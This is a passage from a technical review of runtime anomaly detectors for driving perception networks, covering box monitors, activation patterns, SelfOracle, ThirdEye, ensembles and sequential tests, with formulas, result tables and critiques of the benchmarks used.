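False alarms also depend on the number of neurons. Suppose that a new image comes from the same distribution as the m training images behind a box. Its activation for a given neuron is equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 values, so the chance that it is the highest or the lowest is 2/(m + 1). For d neurons, the chance that at least one leaves its range is therefore at most

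2d / (m + 1)

For handwritten digits, with about 6,000 training images per class and 40 neurons, this limit is 1.3%. For German traffic signs, with about 900 images per class and 84 neurons, it is about 18%. Clustering raises the limit because it leaves fewer images for each box. Henzinger and colleagues found that they had too few traffic sign images for the boxes to stabilize. They used fewer clusters for the signs and enlarged each box by 10%.

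The monitor never raises an alarm on an image that engineers used to build it. If no further normal image would enlarge the boxes, every alarm correctly indicates that the input does not belong to the predicted class. But nobody can confirm that boxes for open-road images meet this condition.

### Tests with withheld classes

Henzinger and colleagues simulated unfamiliar inputs by training each main network on only some of a dataset's classes and then testing it on all of them. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and varied the number of known classes from two upwards. Because the withheld classes come from the same dataset as the known ones, the monitor cannot rely on differences in image style, as it might if the anomalies came from another dataset.

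"Outside the Box" gives the detection and false alarm rates only in bar charts, without percentages. A detection in these charts is any alarm on a wrong prediction, including alarms on familiar images that the network misclassified.

The main alternative to the box monitor was a threshold on the highest softmax value, set at 0.9 or 0.99. This method did poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes. In one test, a network trained on three kinds of clothing tended to give a fourth kind softmax values as extreme as those it gave the first three.

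Henzinger and colleagues also built boxes from the training images plus the test images of the known classes. This necessarily removed the false alarms, because the monitor accepts every image used to build its boxes. Detection often hardly changed, because the larger boxes took in few additional anomalies. For digits with five known and five withheld classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to avoid all false alarms, although the researchers determined this figure from the test results.

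Watching more layers helped mainly when there were few known classes. The monitor raised an alarm if any watched layer was out of range, and the additional alarms were mostly correct. With many known digits, the last hidden layer was enough.

More complicated shapes brought no advantage. Octagons, which also limit the sums and differences of pairs of activations, fit the data more tightly than boxes. But on the digits, boxes in four layers detected more anomalies with fewer false alarms than octagons in one layer.

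A plain box test treats an activation just beyond the limit the same way as one far outside it. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score based on distance and applies boxes to convolutional layers.

### Recording which neurons are on

An earlier monitor, described by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, records only whether each neuron is on (an activation above zero) or off. For each class, it stores the on/off patterns produced by correctly classified training images. It raises an alarm if a new pattern differs from every stored pattern of the predicted class in more than γ neurons, where γ is a threshold the designer chooses.

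In the two-neuron example, all three training images have the pattern "on, on", so this monitor would accept (0.70, 1.10), and even (70, 110). But it can detect some new combinations that a box would accept. If every training image turns on one neuron or the other but never both, "on, on" is a new pattern, while a single box around the same images would include it.

Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a digit-classifying network that misclassified 1.19% of the images. The last column below is calculated from that error rate and the two columns before it.

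| Differences allowed (γ) | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

In a traffic sign network, raising γ from 0 to 3 for the stop sign monitor reduced the share of flagged images from 33% to 4.6% and increased the share of alarms that coincided with an error from 10% to 55%. Cheng and colleagues use the second figure to decide when the stored region is large enough. But the digit test shows that the monitor may miss most errors by then. Both tests used only familiar classes, so they measure how well the monitor finds ordinary mistakes, not how it reacts to unforeseen conditions.

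Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor should be easier to certify than a trained detector, because an alarm proves that the pattern lay outside the stored set. In *EFFECT*, Stammler, Hoefer and colleagues (2023) similarly object that FACER and its predecessor use one learned system to check another, which "only moves the problem". Boxes and stored patterns have an advantage here, because an engineer can trace every alarm to particular neurons. But an alarm proves only that the pattern is new. In the digit test with γ = 0, the main network's answer was correct in about nine out of ten alarms.

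The two kinds of monitor are closely related. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) builds both with one general procedure, and lets a neuron's average value replace zero as the boundary between on and off. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a compromise monitor that stores a limit for each selected neuron and raises an alarm only when more than a set number of them break their limits.

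### Combining evidence from many layers

An input can be slightly unusual in every layer without leaving the normal range in any of them. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, ICML 2021) describes a detector that adds up these small deviations. Like a box monitor, it can be set up without any examples of anomalies.

In each layer, it finds the k stored normal images whose activations are closest to those of the new input and counts how many belong to each class. It then compares these counts with the usual ones for the predicted class:

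T = Σ kᵢ log(kᵢ / (k πᵢ))

Here kᵢ is the number of neighbours from class i, and πᵢ is that class's usual share. Suppose that images classified as stop signs normally have nine stop signs and one other sign among their ten nearest neighbours. An input with that mix gets T = 0, while one with four stop signs and six other signs gets T ≈ 7.5.

The typical size of T varies between layers, so the detector converts it into a p-value, the share of normal inputs with a T at least as large. It then combines the layers by Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values:

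anomaly score = −Σ log p

Suppose three layers give p-values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. At a false alarm rate of 2%, no single layer would raise an alarm. But if the layers were independent, only about 1.6% of normal inputs would have a combined score this high, so the detector would flag the input. Although layers in a network are not independent, the detector can still have a 2% false alarm rate if designers set the threshold on normal images as usual.

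Raghuram and colleagues tested the detector on three pairs of datasets, including CIFAR-10 with the new object classes of CIFAR-100 as anomalies. In every comparison, it beat the two other methods that use no anomaly examples. It did worse than the covariance-based distance method described in the first section, but the researchers had given that method anomalies from half of the unfamiliar classes. They tested all the methods on the other half.

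The benefit of using many layers depended on the anomaly. For one kind of adversarial change to house-number images, average precision was 0.63 with the last layer alone and 0.74 with all layers. For another attack, on CIFAR-10, using the last layer alone worked as well as using all layers, probably because that attack works directly on the last layer's scores.

### Checking each object in a street scene

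The monitors described so far give one verdict per image, which is too coarse for a street scene with twenty road users. An object detector outputs a list of rectangles, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian". *BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies box monitors to each detection separately. It uses Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first proposes up to 1,000 regions in an image and then classifies each one. The monitor compares each region's 1,024 activations near the output with the boxes for the region's predicted class.

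BAM uses far more boxes than the original monitor, about one for every 100 to 300 training objects, and up to nearly 8,000 for one class. Boxes this small need a margin to be useful because, by the calculation above, a new car could be expected to fall outside a box built from 100 cars in as many as 20 of the 1,024 neurons. Wu and colleagues enlarge the boxes until they accept 95% of familiar objects.

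They compare BAM with VOS, a method that changes and retrains the main network and describes each class as a single cloud of points around a centre. A class such as pedestrians may form several separate groups, which many small boxes can follow more closely. At a false alarm rate of 5%, recall for one version of Faster R-CNN was as follows:

| Driving data used for training | Source of unfamiliar objects | VOS | BAM |
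|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 51% | 62% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 58% | 69% |
| BDD100K | PASCAL VOC | 46% | 52% |
| KITTI | MS-COCO | 84% | 96% |
| KITTI | OpenImages | 92% | 98% |
| KITTI | PASCAL VOC | 81% | 95% |

Across three versions of the network, BAM did better in 16 of 18 comparisons. Results differed more between the two driving datasets than between the methods. One plausible reason is that BDD100K has more varied scenes, so its boxes have to cover more of the space where anomalies may fall. The unfamiliar objects also came from general photo collections, and their surroundings may have made them easier to detect than a lost mattress on an ordinary road.

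Other researchers have since used the same method on text. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) draws boxes around the activations that fine-tuning questions produce in a specialised language model, and treats a new question as off-topic if its activations fall outside every box.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Some of the mistakes attributed to these monitors were errors in the test data. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used set of 1,852 OpenImages pictures that should contain no familiar objects. With the help of a second object detector, the researchers found familiar objects in 104 of the pictures. These objects accounted for about 13% of the main networks' detections in the set. When a network correctly detected a car, for example, and the monitor accepted it, the benchmark counted a missed anomaly. Removing the faulty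 pictures lowered the share of missed anomalies by 5.6 percentage points for networks trained on BDD100K and by 9.9 points for those trained on PASCAL VOC.

The normal images have the opposite fault, since about 17% of the BDD100K images and 9% of the PASCAL VOC images contain objects outside the network's categories. If the network mistakes a camel for a familiar animal and the monitor flags the mistake, the usual procedure counts that correct warning as a false alarm. To keep false alarms at 5%, the designer then has to loosen the threshold, which makes the monitor miss more real anomalies.

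Wu and colleagues also found that unusual members of familiar classes, such as oddly shaped birds, often received higher anomaly scores than truly unfamiliar objects. Leaving out these unusual members reduced BAM's share of missed anomalies from 53% to 45% in one test. This improvement is less convincing than the others because the excluded objects still belong to familiar classes, and a car will meet pedestrians who look just as unusual for their class. The researchers recommend reporting results both with and without such objects.

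Even with cleaner data, recall was modest. Wu and colleagues built two new test sets of 1,000 images each, one with objects similar to the familiar classes and one with very different objects or none. For a version of the fast object detector YOLOv10 trained on BDD100K, BAM caught 22% of the false detections in the first set and 25% in the second, at a 5% false alarm rate. A filter based on nearest neighbours caught 30% and 33%. The researchers had already retrained this network to make fewer such mistakes, so those that remained were probably harder to catch.

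### Filtering compared with retraining

That retraining is the other half of their proposal. Wu and colleagues add about 2,000 images of objects that resemble the familiar classes without belonging to them, and teach the network to treat these objects as background. The table gives the number of false detections on the two new test sets together, for three object detectors trained on BDD100K:

| Object detector | Original | With nearest-neighbour filter | Retrained | Retrained, with filter |
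|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 |
| Faster R-CNN | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 |
| RT-DETR | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 |

The filter alone removed 39% to 50% of the false detections, and retraining alone removed 68% to 85%. Retraining lowered YOLOv10's accuracy on familiar objects by about one percentage point. Retraining also worked for a known problem. After the network was retrained on 100 pictures of horses, its pedestrian detections in other horse pictures fell from more than 1,000 to about 300.

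Fewer false detections do not always make a car safer, however. A car will brake for a horse that its network mistakes for a pedestrian, but it may drive on if the network treats the horse as background. Ilyas and colleagues avoid this problem by using an extra class for unknown objects, which keeps the horse on the list of detected objects.

A filter such as BAM can also keep the object and mark it as unknown. But it examines only what the main network has detected, so it cannot reveal an obstacle that the network overlooked. *Safety monitors* that check the output against other information may help with some of these errors. *Runtime Monitoring Abnormalities in Object Detection With Spatial and Temporal Abstractions* (2026), for example, checks whether detections fit spatial patterns in the training labels and are consistent from one image to the next.

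### Memory and running cost

A box stores two numbers per neuron, no matter how many images were used to build it, and checking it takes at most two comparisons per neuron. On a laptop, Henzinger and colleagues' monitor checked four layers for 10,000 digit images in about 2 seconds, or 0.2 milliseconds per image. With octagons instead of boxes, it took 121 seconds. Building the digit monitor took under three minutes, nearly all of it spent on clustering.

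On-off patterns take more memory and computing time. Cheng and colleagues store them in binary decision diagrams, a compact form for large sets of bit patterns, which can handle about 200 neurons in practice. For the stop sign monitor, they kept only the quarter of the 84 neurons that most influenced the output. When Henzinger and colleagues tried to store patterns for all the neurons in a layer of that size, the program ran out of its 8 gigabytes of memory. It worked with 40 neurons, but took 17 seconds for the 10,000 digits.

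The layer-by-layer detector has to keep a set of normal images for comparison and search it for every input. One layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 65,536 activations, which Raghuram and colleagues compress to 330 numbers. One round of their CIFAR-10 tests took 2.7 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for the covariance-based method and 143 minutes for the slowest competitor.

Such timings are hard to compare because they come from different networks and computers. Stammler and colleagues therefore built EFFECT, which runs several detectors on the recorded activations of the same network and measures their accuracy, computing time and memory use.

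For object detectors, the extra time and memory depend mainly on the number of boxes. With KITTI, BAM raised the average processing time from 40.8 to 41.1 milliseconds. With BDD100K and 7,000 boxes for cars, the time for an image with 1,000 proposed regions rose from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds. At four bytes per number, those 7,000 boxes occupy about 57 megabytes. The nearest-neighbour filter needed only 4 megabytes and added 0.3 milliseconds per detection. BAM's extra 9 milliseconds are acceptable for most purposes, since a car at 100 km/h travels about 25 centimetres in that time.

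## SelfOracle and later detectors for driving systems

SelfOracle is an anomaly detector for camera-based driving that reconstructs each camera image and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it gave warning before a simulated car crashed or left the road. The tests of FACER and the box monitors counted flagged images or objects, which is less direct evidence of whether an alarm would have prevented harm.

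Like a box monitor, SelfOracle needs only normal data. But it uses only the camera image and nothing from inside the main network, so engineers can add it to any driving system with a camera.

### Rebuilding an image

An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between normal images and their rebuilt versions. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the network has to rely on patterns in the training images, such as a grey road at the bottom and blue sky at the top. If a new image lacks those patterns, the rebuilt version should match it less closely.

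The anomaly score is the rebuilding error, the average squared difference between the pixel values x of the image and the pixel values x′ of its rebuilt version:

e = (1/n) Σ (x − x′)²

where n is the number of pixel values.

The version of SelfOracle that caught the most crashes uses a variational autoencoder. Its encoder outputs a small range of codes instead of a single code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a random code within that range. Each code has only two numbers, so the rebuilt image can show little more than a typical view of the road.

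Averaging the error over the whole image makes the score far more sensitive to weather, such as fog that changes nearly every pixel, than to objects. In one example, the errors on normal images had a mean of about 0.038 and a standard deviation of about 0.010. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a piece of lost cargo covers a thousandth of the image, the cargo would add at most 0.001 to the error, a tenth of the standard deviation, even if every one of its pixels were as wrong as possible.

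An autoencoder can reconstruct some unfamiliar images well, for reasons covered in a later section, so a low reconstruction error does not prove that an image is familiar.

### From rebuilding errors to an alarm

A single odd frame rarely affects how a car drives, so SelfOracle averages the error over the last k frames and compares this average with a threshold θ. Stocco and colleagues found that varying k between 4 and 15 made little difference.

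SelfOracle fits a smooth curve to all the errors on normal images and uses the curve to calculate the threshold for a chosen false alarm rate ε. Reading the threshold directly from the errors works badly when ε is small. With 5,000 normal images and a rate of 1 in 10,000, for example, the expected number of images above the threshold is only 0.5.

In the simplest case, the errors follow an exponential distribution, in which small errors are the most common and the probability falls steadily as the error grows. If the mean error is 0.02, the probability of an error above θ is exp(−θ/0.02). Setting this equal to a false alarm rate of 0.001 gives

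θ = 0.02 × ln(1000) ≈ 0.138

which is about seven times the mean.

Real rebuilding errors cluster around a typical value, because the autoencoder never rebuilds an image perfectly. SelfOracle therefore uses the gamma distribution, which has a second parameter for the shape of the curve:

f(e) = β^α e^(α−1) exp(−βe) / Γ(α)

Here α sets the shape, β sets the scale, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. When α = 1, the distribution is exponential. For one autoencoder, the fitted values were α = 15 and β = 392, which give thresholds of about 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5%, 0.065 for 1% and 0.076 for 0.1%. The 0.1% threshold is only twice the mean error because the fitted distribution is much narrower than an exponential distribution.

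Stocco and colleagues justify the gamma distribution by assuming that each pixel's error is normally distributed, so that the reconstruction error is a sum of squared normal values. Such a sum has exactly a gamma distribution only if the pixel errors are independent and have equal variance. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the gamma distribution is an approximation, and it is hardest to check in the far tail, where the threshold lies.

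### Crashes in a simulator

The main networks tested were three publicly available steering networks, which had learned from human driving to convert a camera image into a steering angle. A single output from such a network is hard to call wrong, because several angles may be acceptable and a small mistake matters only if others follow. Stocco and colleagues therefore counted failures of the whole car, namely collisions and departures from the road. The simulator recorded a failure whenever the car touched anything other than the road surface, then put the car back on the track further along.

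The researchers trained the steering networks and the autoencoders on sunny laps of three tracks. They then ran each steering network on each track in eight conditions: sun, a cycle of day and night, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with rain, snow or fog. This made 72 simulations of two laps each. The weather strengthened and weakened in a one-minute loop, with rain varying from 100 to 10,000 drops per second. All the anomalies were simulated changes in weather or light.

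An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it left enough time to react. The researchers set this time at the last 50 frames before each failure, a little over four seconds, so SelfOracle had to raise its alarm in the 30 frames before those. At its top speed of 30 mph, the car travelled about 54 metres in four seconds.

The table gives results for three versions of SelfOracle and for DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares each image with stored training images. Recall is the share of failures predicted in time. The false alarm rates are shares of 30-frame windows.

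| Detector | AUROC | Chosen rate ε | Recall | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.92 | 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| | | 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.91 | 5% | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| | | 1% | 60% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Prediction from earlier frames | 0.92 | 5% | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |
| | | 1% | 4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 0.80 | 5% | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |
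| | | 1% | 21% | 6.3% | 4.0% |

For the two autoencoders, the false alarm rate in sunshine was close to the chosen 5%, which supports the gamma fit. Since each window lasts up to three seconds, that rate amounts to roughly one false alarm a minute. At the 1% setting, false alarms fell to about one every 25 minutes, but the variational autoencoder missed 44% of the failures. These sunny laps were on the same tracks as the training laps, so the rates are weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur on a sunny road that is new to the autoencoder.

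In changed conditions, only 28% of the variational autoencoder's alarms at the 5% setting came before a failure. Many of the others probably occurred in light rain or thin fog that the steering network could handle.

The third detector in the table predicts each frame from the frames before it and uses the prediction error as its score. It separated dangerous windows from normal ones as well as the autoencoders did, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught only 10% of the failures. It raised no false alarms in sunshine, although the designers had allowed 5%, so the gamma curve evidently set its threshold much too high. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most failures if the method for setting its threshold does not suit it.

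Stocco and colleagues also varied how long before a failure SelfOracle had to raise the alarm, to leave time for reacting. Its performance declined only slightly as this interval increased to 60 frames, or about six seconds. They advise caution about this result because the bad weather in their simulations built up gradually and was often visible long before a crash. SelfOracle detected the weather rather than the approaching crash, so it would give much less warning of a sudden event such as a patch of glare after a bend.

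### Retraining the detector on its false alarms

Some false alarms occur when the steering network can handle conditions, such as light rain, that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct. In *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, Stocco and Tonella propose collecting images of such conditions while the car drives and adding them to the autoencoder's training data. The images need no labels, because an autoencoder learns from images alone.

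The difficulty lies in recognising which alarms were false. Stocco and Tonella compared two signs that the car was driving well despite an alarm:

- **Low uncertainty.** The steering network processes the same image many times, with a different random selection of neurons switched off each time. If the steering angles hardly vary, the method treats the network as confident. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout.
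- **Good position.** The car stays within 1.5 metres of its ideal path along the middle of the road.

They tested the idea on one simulated track, in sunshine and in rain with at most a tenth of the earlier maximum number of drops. The false alarm rates before and after retraining were:

| Condition | False alarms before | False alarms after | Share recognised by low uncertainty | Share recognised by position |
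|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 65 (5.1%) | 1 (0.1%) | 98% | 46% |
| Light rain | 143 (13.5%) | 13 (1.1%) | 94% | 45% |

The last two columns refer to the alarms before retraining. The reduction is large, but the retrained autoencoder was tested on the same track and in the same kind of weather as in the images used to retrain it.

Retraining can also make the detector treat a real hazard as normal. Suppose a car drives into thick fog on a straight road and stays in its lane because the road requires no steering. The method classes the resulting alarms as false and adds the foggy images to the training data. The next time the car meets fog, perhaps just before a bend, the autoencoder rebuilds the images well and raises no alarm. Stocco and Tonella recognise this danger but report that it did not occur in their experiment, where the detector caught both failures in the rain before and after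 retraining. Two failures are very little evidence, since a detector that catches only half of all failures would still have a 25% chance of catching both.

Low uncertainty is not a reliable sign of safety either. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) used the dropout method on its own as a detector. Their best version missed 17% of the failures in moderately bad weather, even though they had chosen its settings because they worked well in these tests. If a system uses low uncertainty to decide which alarms were false, some images from just before a crash may enter the training data as normal.

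Each retraining also produces a new detector, so earlier test results no longer apply. Stocco and Tonella therefore call for a fixed set of tests that every new version must pass. These tests could include recordings of known hazards, but they could not show whether the detector had become less sensitive to unknown ones.

### Attention maps and disagreement between networks

A detector that analyses only the camera image cannot detect a problem that lies entirely in the main network. If the steering network has learned to take one bend badly, it will leave the road there even on a clear day, when the image looks normal. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) therefore monitors which parts of the image influence the steering.

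The detector ThirdEye calculates an attention map, which gives the derivative of the steering angle with respect to each pixel, or how much a small change in that pixel would alter the angle. These derivatives fluctuate a lot, so ThirdEye averages the maps from 20 copies of the image with random noise added. In normal driving, the map is brightest along the edges of the lane. Before a failure, the bright areas often spread to trees and other parts of the background.

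ThirdEye then reduces the map to a score in one of three ways: its average brightness, its average change since the previous frame, or an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it. It takes the highest or average score within one second of driving and sets the threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, as SelfOracle does.

The test covered 349 failures in the same simulator. About a third came from severe or moderate weather. The rest occurred in sunshine, with 20 steering networks that a program had deliberately damaged by imitating mistakes developers really make, such as mislabelling some of the training data.

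When ThirdEye used the change between successive maps as its score, it predicted 99% of all failures one to three seconds ahead, compared with 86% for SelfOracle. In one example, a damaged network drove straight on at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds before the car left the road, while SelfOracle's rose only afterwards, when the camera was pointing at grass.

This ranking did not survive a later test. The recordings came from computers that ran the simulator at different frame rates, but the ThirdEye study had treated every 15 frames as one second. Grewal and colleagues used the actual frame rate of each recording, which left 265 failures. They also chose the best threshold for each detector. The last four columns of the table give the F₃ score,

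F₃ = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

which combines precision and recall but gives recall much more weight. The values are percentages.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F₃, severe weather | F₃, moderate weather | F₃, damaged networks | F₃, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78 | 94 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
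| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96 | 94 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |

SelfOracle now did better in bad weather and ThirdEye did better with damaged networks, as their designs would suggest. In the original study, the average F₃ was 57 for SelfOracle and 85 for ThirdEye. Counting each second differently and using different thresholds reversed the detectors' ranking.

The ensembles in the last two rows are simpler. Each consists of several copies of the steering network, trained from different random starting weights. The copies tend to agree on images like those in the training data, where they all learned the same answers, and to disagree on other images, so the anomaly score is the variance of their steering angles. An ensemble of five took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. ThirdEye took about a hundred times as long as the ensembles.

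The ensemble's result on damaged networks is harder to interpret. Grewal and colleagues built the ensembles only from networks that drove well in sunshine, and they seem to have applied them to recordings of cars driven by the damaged networks. If so, the ensemble measured how uncertain the undamaged networks were about the view from a car drifting towards the edge of the road. This is a useful signal, but it does not measure the uncertainty of the network that was steering.

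Precision would also be much lower on real roads, where failures are rarer than in these recordings. The researchers had set out to produce failures, and precision falls quickly as anomalies become rare, as the first section showed.

### Statistical tests over time

SelfOracle averages successive errors, so a few very large ones and many slightly raised ones can produce the same score. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a statistical test that accumulates evidence instead. It works in four steps:

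1. A variational autoencoder produces several rebuilt versions of each camera image, for example ten, from different random codes.
2. The detector converts each rebuilding error into a p-value, the share of a separate set of normal images with an error at least as large.
3. It combines the p-values into a single number M, which becomes large only if many of them are small.
4. It adds up the evidence from successive images and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

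For the third step, the detector multiplies one factor for each p-value:

M(ε) = Π ε pᵢ^(ε−1)

It then averages this product over all values of ε between 0 and 1, where ε is a parameter of the test, not a false alarm rate. With ε = 0.5, each factor is 1 / (2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5. Ten such p-values give a product of nearly 10 million, while ten p-values of 0.5 give about 0.03.

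The fourth step uses a running total S, which the detector updates after every image:

S ← max(0, S + log M − δ)

The constant δ pulls the total back towards zero while the images look normal. With δ = 6 and an alarm threshold of 156, a log M that stays at 5 never raises an alarm, but one that stays at 20 raises an alarm after 12 images.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested the detector on a simulated emergency brake. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car about 100 metres ahead while the test car approached at 90 to 100 km/h. The training images contained rain up to level 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. In 92 of the 200 test runs, the rain rose above that level. The rain affected only the images, not the tyres' grip. In one such run, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the test car hit the stopped one.

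With ten rebuilt versions per image, the detector raised an alarm in all 92 runs with heavy rain and in none of the other 108. The alarm came on average 0.93 seconds after the rain passed level 20, and a car at 97 km/h travels 25 metres in that time. The rain increased gradually, so the distance estimate would usually still have been fairly good at that point. The researchers searched for settings that kept the delay short, apparently on these same 200 runs, so the perfect score probably overstates the detector's accuracy somewhat.

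The other test used an attack in which two black lines were painted on a simulated road to mislead a network that controlled the whole car. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, the driving system coped with the strange input. Every run contained an attack, so this test gives no false alarm rate.

In theory, if a new image comes from the same distribution as the normal ones, its p-value falls below 0.01 about 1% of the time, whatever score the detector uses. But the product M is a fair test only if the p-values are independent, and these come from ten rebuilt versions of one image, which share whatever is unusual about it. In one normal run, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed limit sign badly, which lowered the p-values together. The alarm threshold therefore has to be set by trials, as it is for most detectors.

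Producing ten versions of every image takes 37 milliseconds, nearly ten times as long as the braking network itself. A second design replaces the autoencoder with a network that maps normal images close to a fixed point and uses each image's distance from that point as its score. It calculates one p-value per image and combines those of the last ten or twenty. This design takes 2.2 milliseconds. With twenty images, it also separated the 200 runs perfectly and raised its alarms after 0.66 seconds.

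### Language models as a second stage

Some hazards involve ordinary-looking objects whose surroundings change their meaning, such as traffic lights carried on a truck. A driving system may brake for a red light moving down the highway, even though the pixels and the reconstruction error may both be normal.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a two-stage anomaly detector for robots. In the fast stage, a language model converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector compares this embedding with those from the robot's earlier experience and flags the scene as an anomaly if the difference is large. In the slow stage, which runs only after an anomaly is flagged, a large language model reasons about whether the anomaly calls for a safety measure. For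 example, a traffic light on a truck might call for one, but an unusual advertisement beside the road would not.

The fast stage does not need a large model, and it compared well with having a language model reason about every scene. The researchers tested it on written descriptions of scenes in three synthetic environments, and tested the full system in a simulation of a fast-moving drone. They also ran an experiment in a realistic self-driving environment, where they tried image embeddings as well. The simulated and synthetic tests do not show how well the detector works when a camera system has to produce the descriptions and leaves out the object that matters.

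The second stage addresses the problem of rare events. In the first section's example, only 0.2% of the alarms were justified. If a second stage dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correct ones, about 15% of the remaining alarms would be justified. But the fast stage would still trigger the slow one about 1.5 times a second, too often for a large model, so the fast stage itself needs a much lower false alarm rate.

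Reasoning also takes time, and a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres during a two-second wait. The system therefore links the detector to a planner that prepares fallback manoeuvres, so that a safe one is still possible when the reasoning finishes.

### Predicting instead of rebuilding

A network that predicts how a scene will develop, often called a world model, can serve as an anomaly detector if an alarm is raised when its prediction differs greatly from what happens. The version of SelfOracle that predicted each frame from earlier ones was a simple detector of this kind. Predicting pixels is wasteful, however, because much of the error comes from details, such as moving leaves, that do not affect safety.

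A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, avoids this by predicting embeddings instead of pixels. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the list of road users that a driving system tracks. The list records each one's position, speed and direction every half second.

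During training, a program hides four moments from an object's record. An encoder converts the rest into embeddings, from which a small second network predicts the embeddings of the hidden moments. The correct embeddings come from a copy of the encoder that receives the whole record and whose weights slowly follow the original's. This is self-supervised learning, because the correct answers come from the data instead of human labels. After training, the detector keeps only the encoder, reduces each object's record to 32 numbers and applies a standard outlier-detection method.

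The test used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 real traffic scenes, each 20 seconds long. Fertig and colleagues used the tracks of 3,841 objects as normal data and made synthetic anomalies by copying each track and raising the speed at a single moment by about 5 metres per second. This imitates a brief sensor or tracking error.

| Input to the outlier method | Outlier method | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 5% false alarms |
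|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tracks | Angle-based | 0.59 | 1% | 5% |
| Original tracks | Mixture of bell curves | 0.70 | 15% | 29% |
| JEPA embeddings | Angle-based | 0.88 | 23% | 53% |
| JEPA embeddings | Mixture of bell curves | 0.79 | 11% | 39% |

The embeddings clearly help, although the mixture method caught slightly fewer errors with them at the strictest setting. But the comparison omits an obvious alternative, a simple check on the change in speed, which might catch many of these errors without a neural network. A jump of 5 metres per second within half a second is an acceleration of 10 m/s², more than almost any ordinary car can reach, and in most cases an equally abrupt slowdown follows. The embeddings would be more valuable for anomalies that no simple rule describes, such as the backwards pickup in Phoenix, but the experiment contains none of those.

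A detector for tracked objects also has many chances to raise a false alarm, because the scenes contain more than 20 such objects on average. A false alarm rate of 5% per object means about one false alarm every 20 seconds, and a rate of 1% means one every minute and a half. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles for unknown hazards after approval, and Fertig and colleagues intend the detector to select recordings for engineers to examine later, not to make the car brake. A false alarm therefore does much less harm, but the detector doesn't protect the first car that meets an unknown triggering condition.

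## A test of perfect detectors: unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

SelfOracle raised many alarms in weather that the steering network handled well, and it could not detect a network that steered badly on a clear day. Unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones that the main network gets wrong, although many tests of anomaly detectors treat the two as the same. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge detectors by the wrong answers they catch. To support this, they calculated how many errors would get past a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input.

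### Two targets

Let f(x) be the main network's answer for an input x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. The network's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An input x is out-of-model-scope when the network's answer f(x) differs from the correct answer Ω(x). A perfect detector of wrong answers raises an alarm on exactly these inputs, whereas a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector raises an alarm exactly when x does not come from the distribution that produced the training data.

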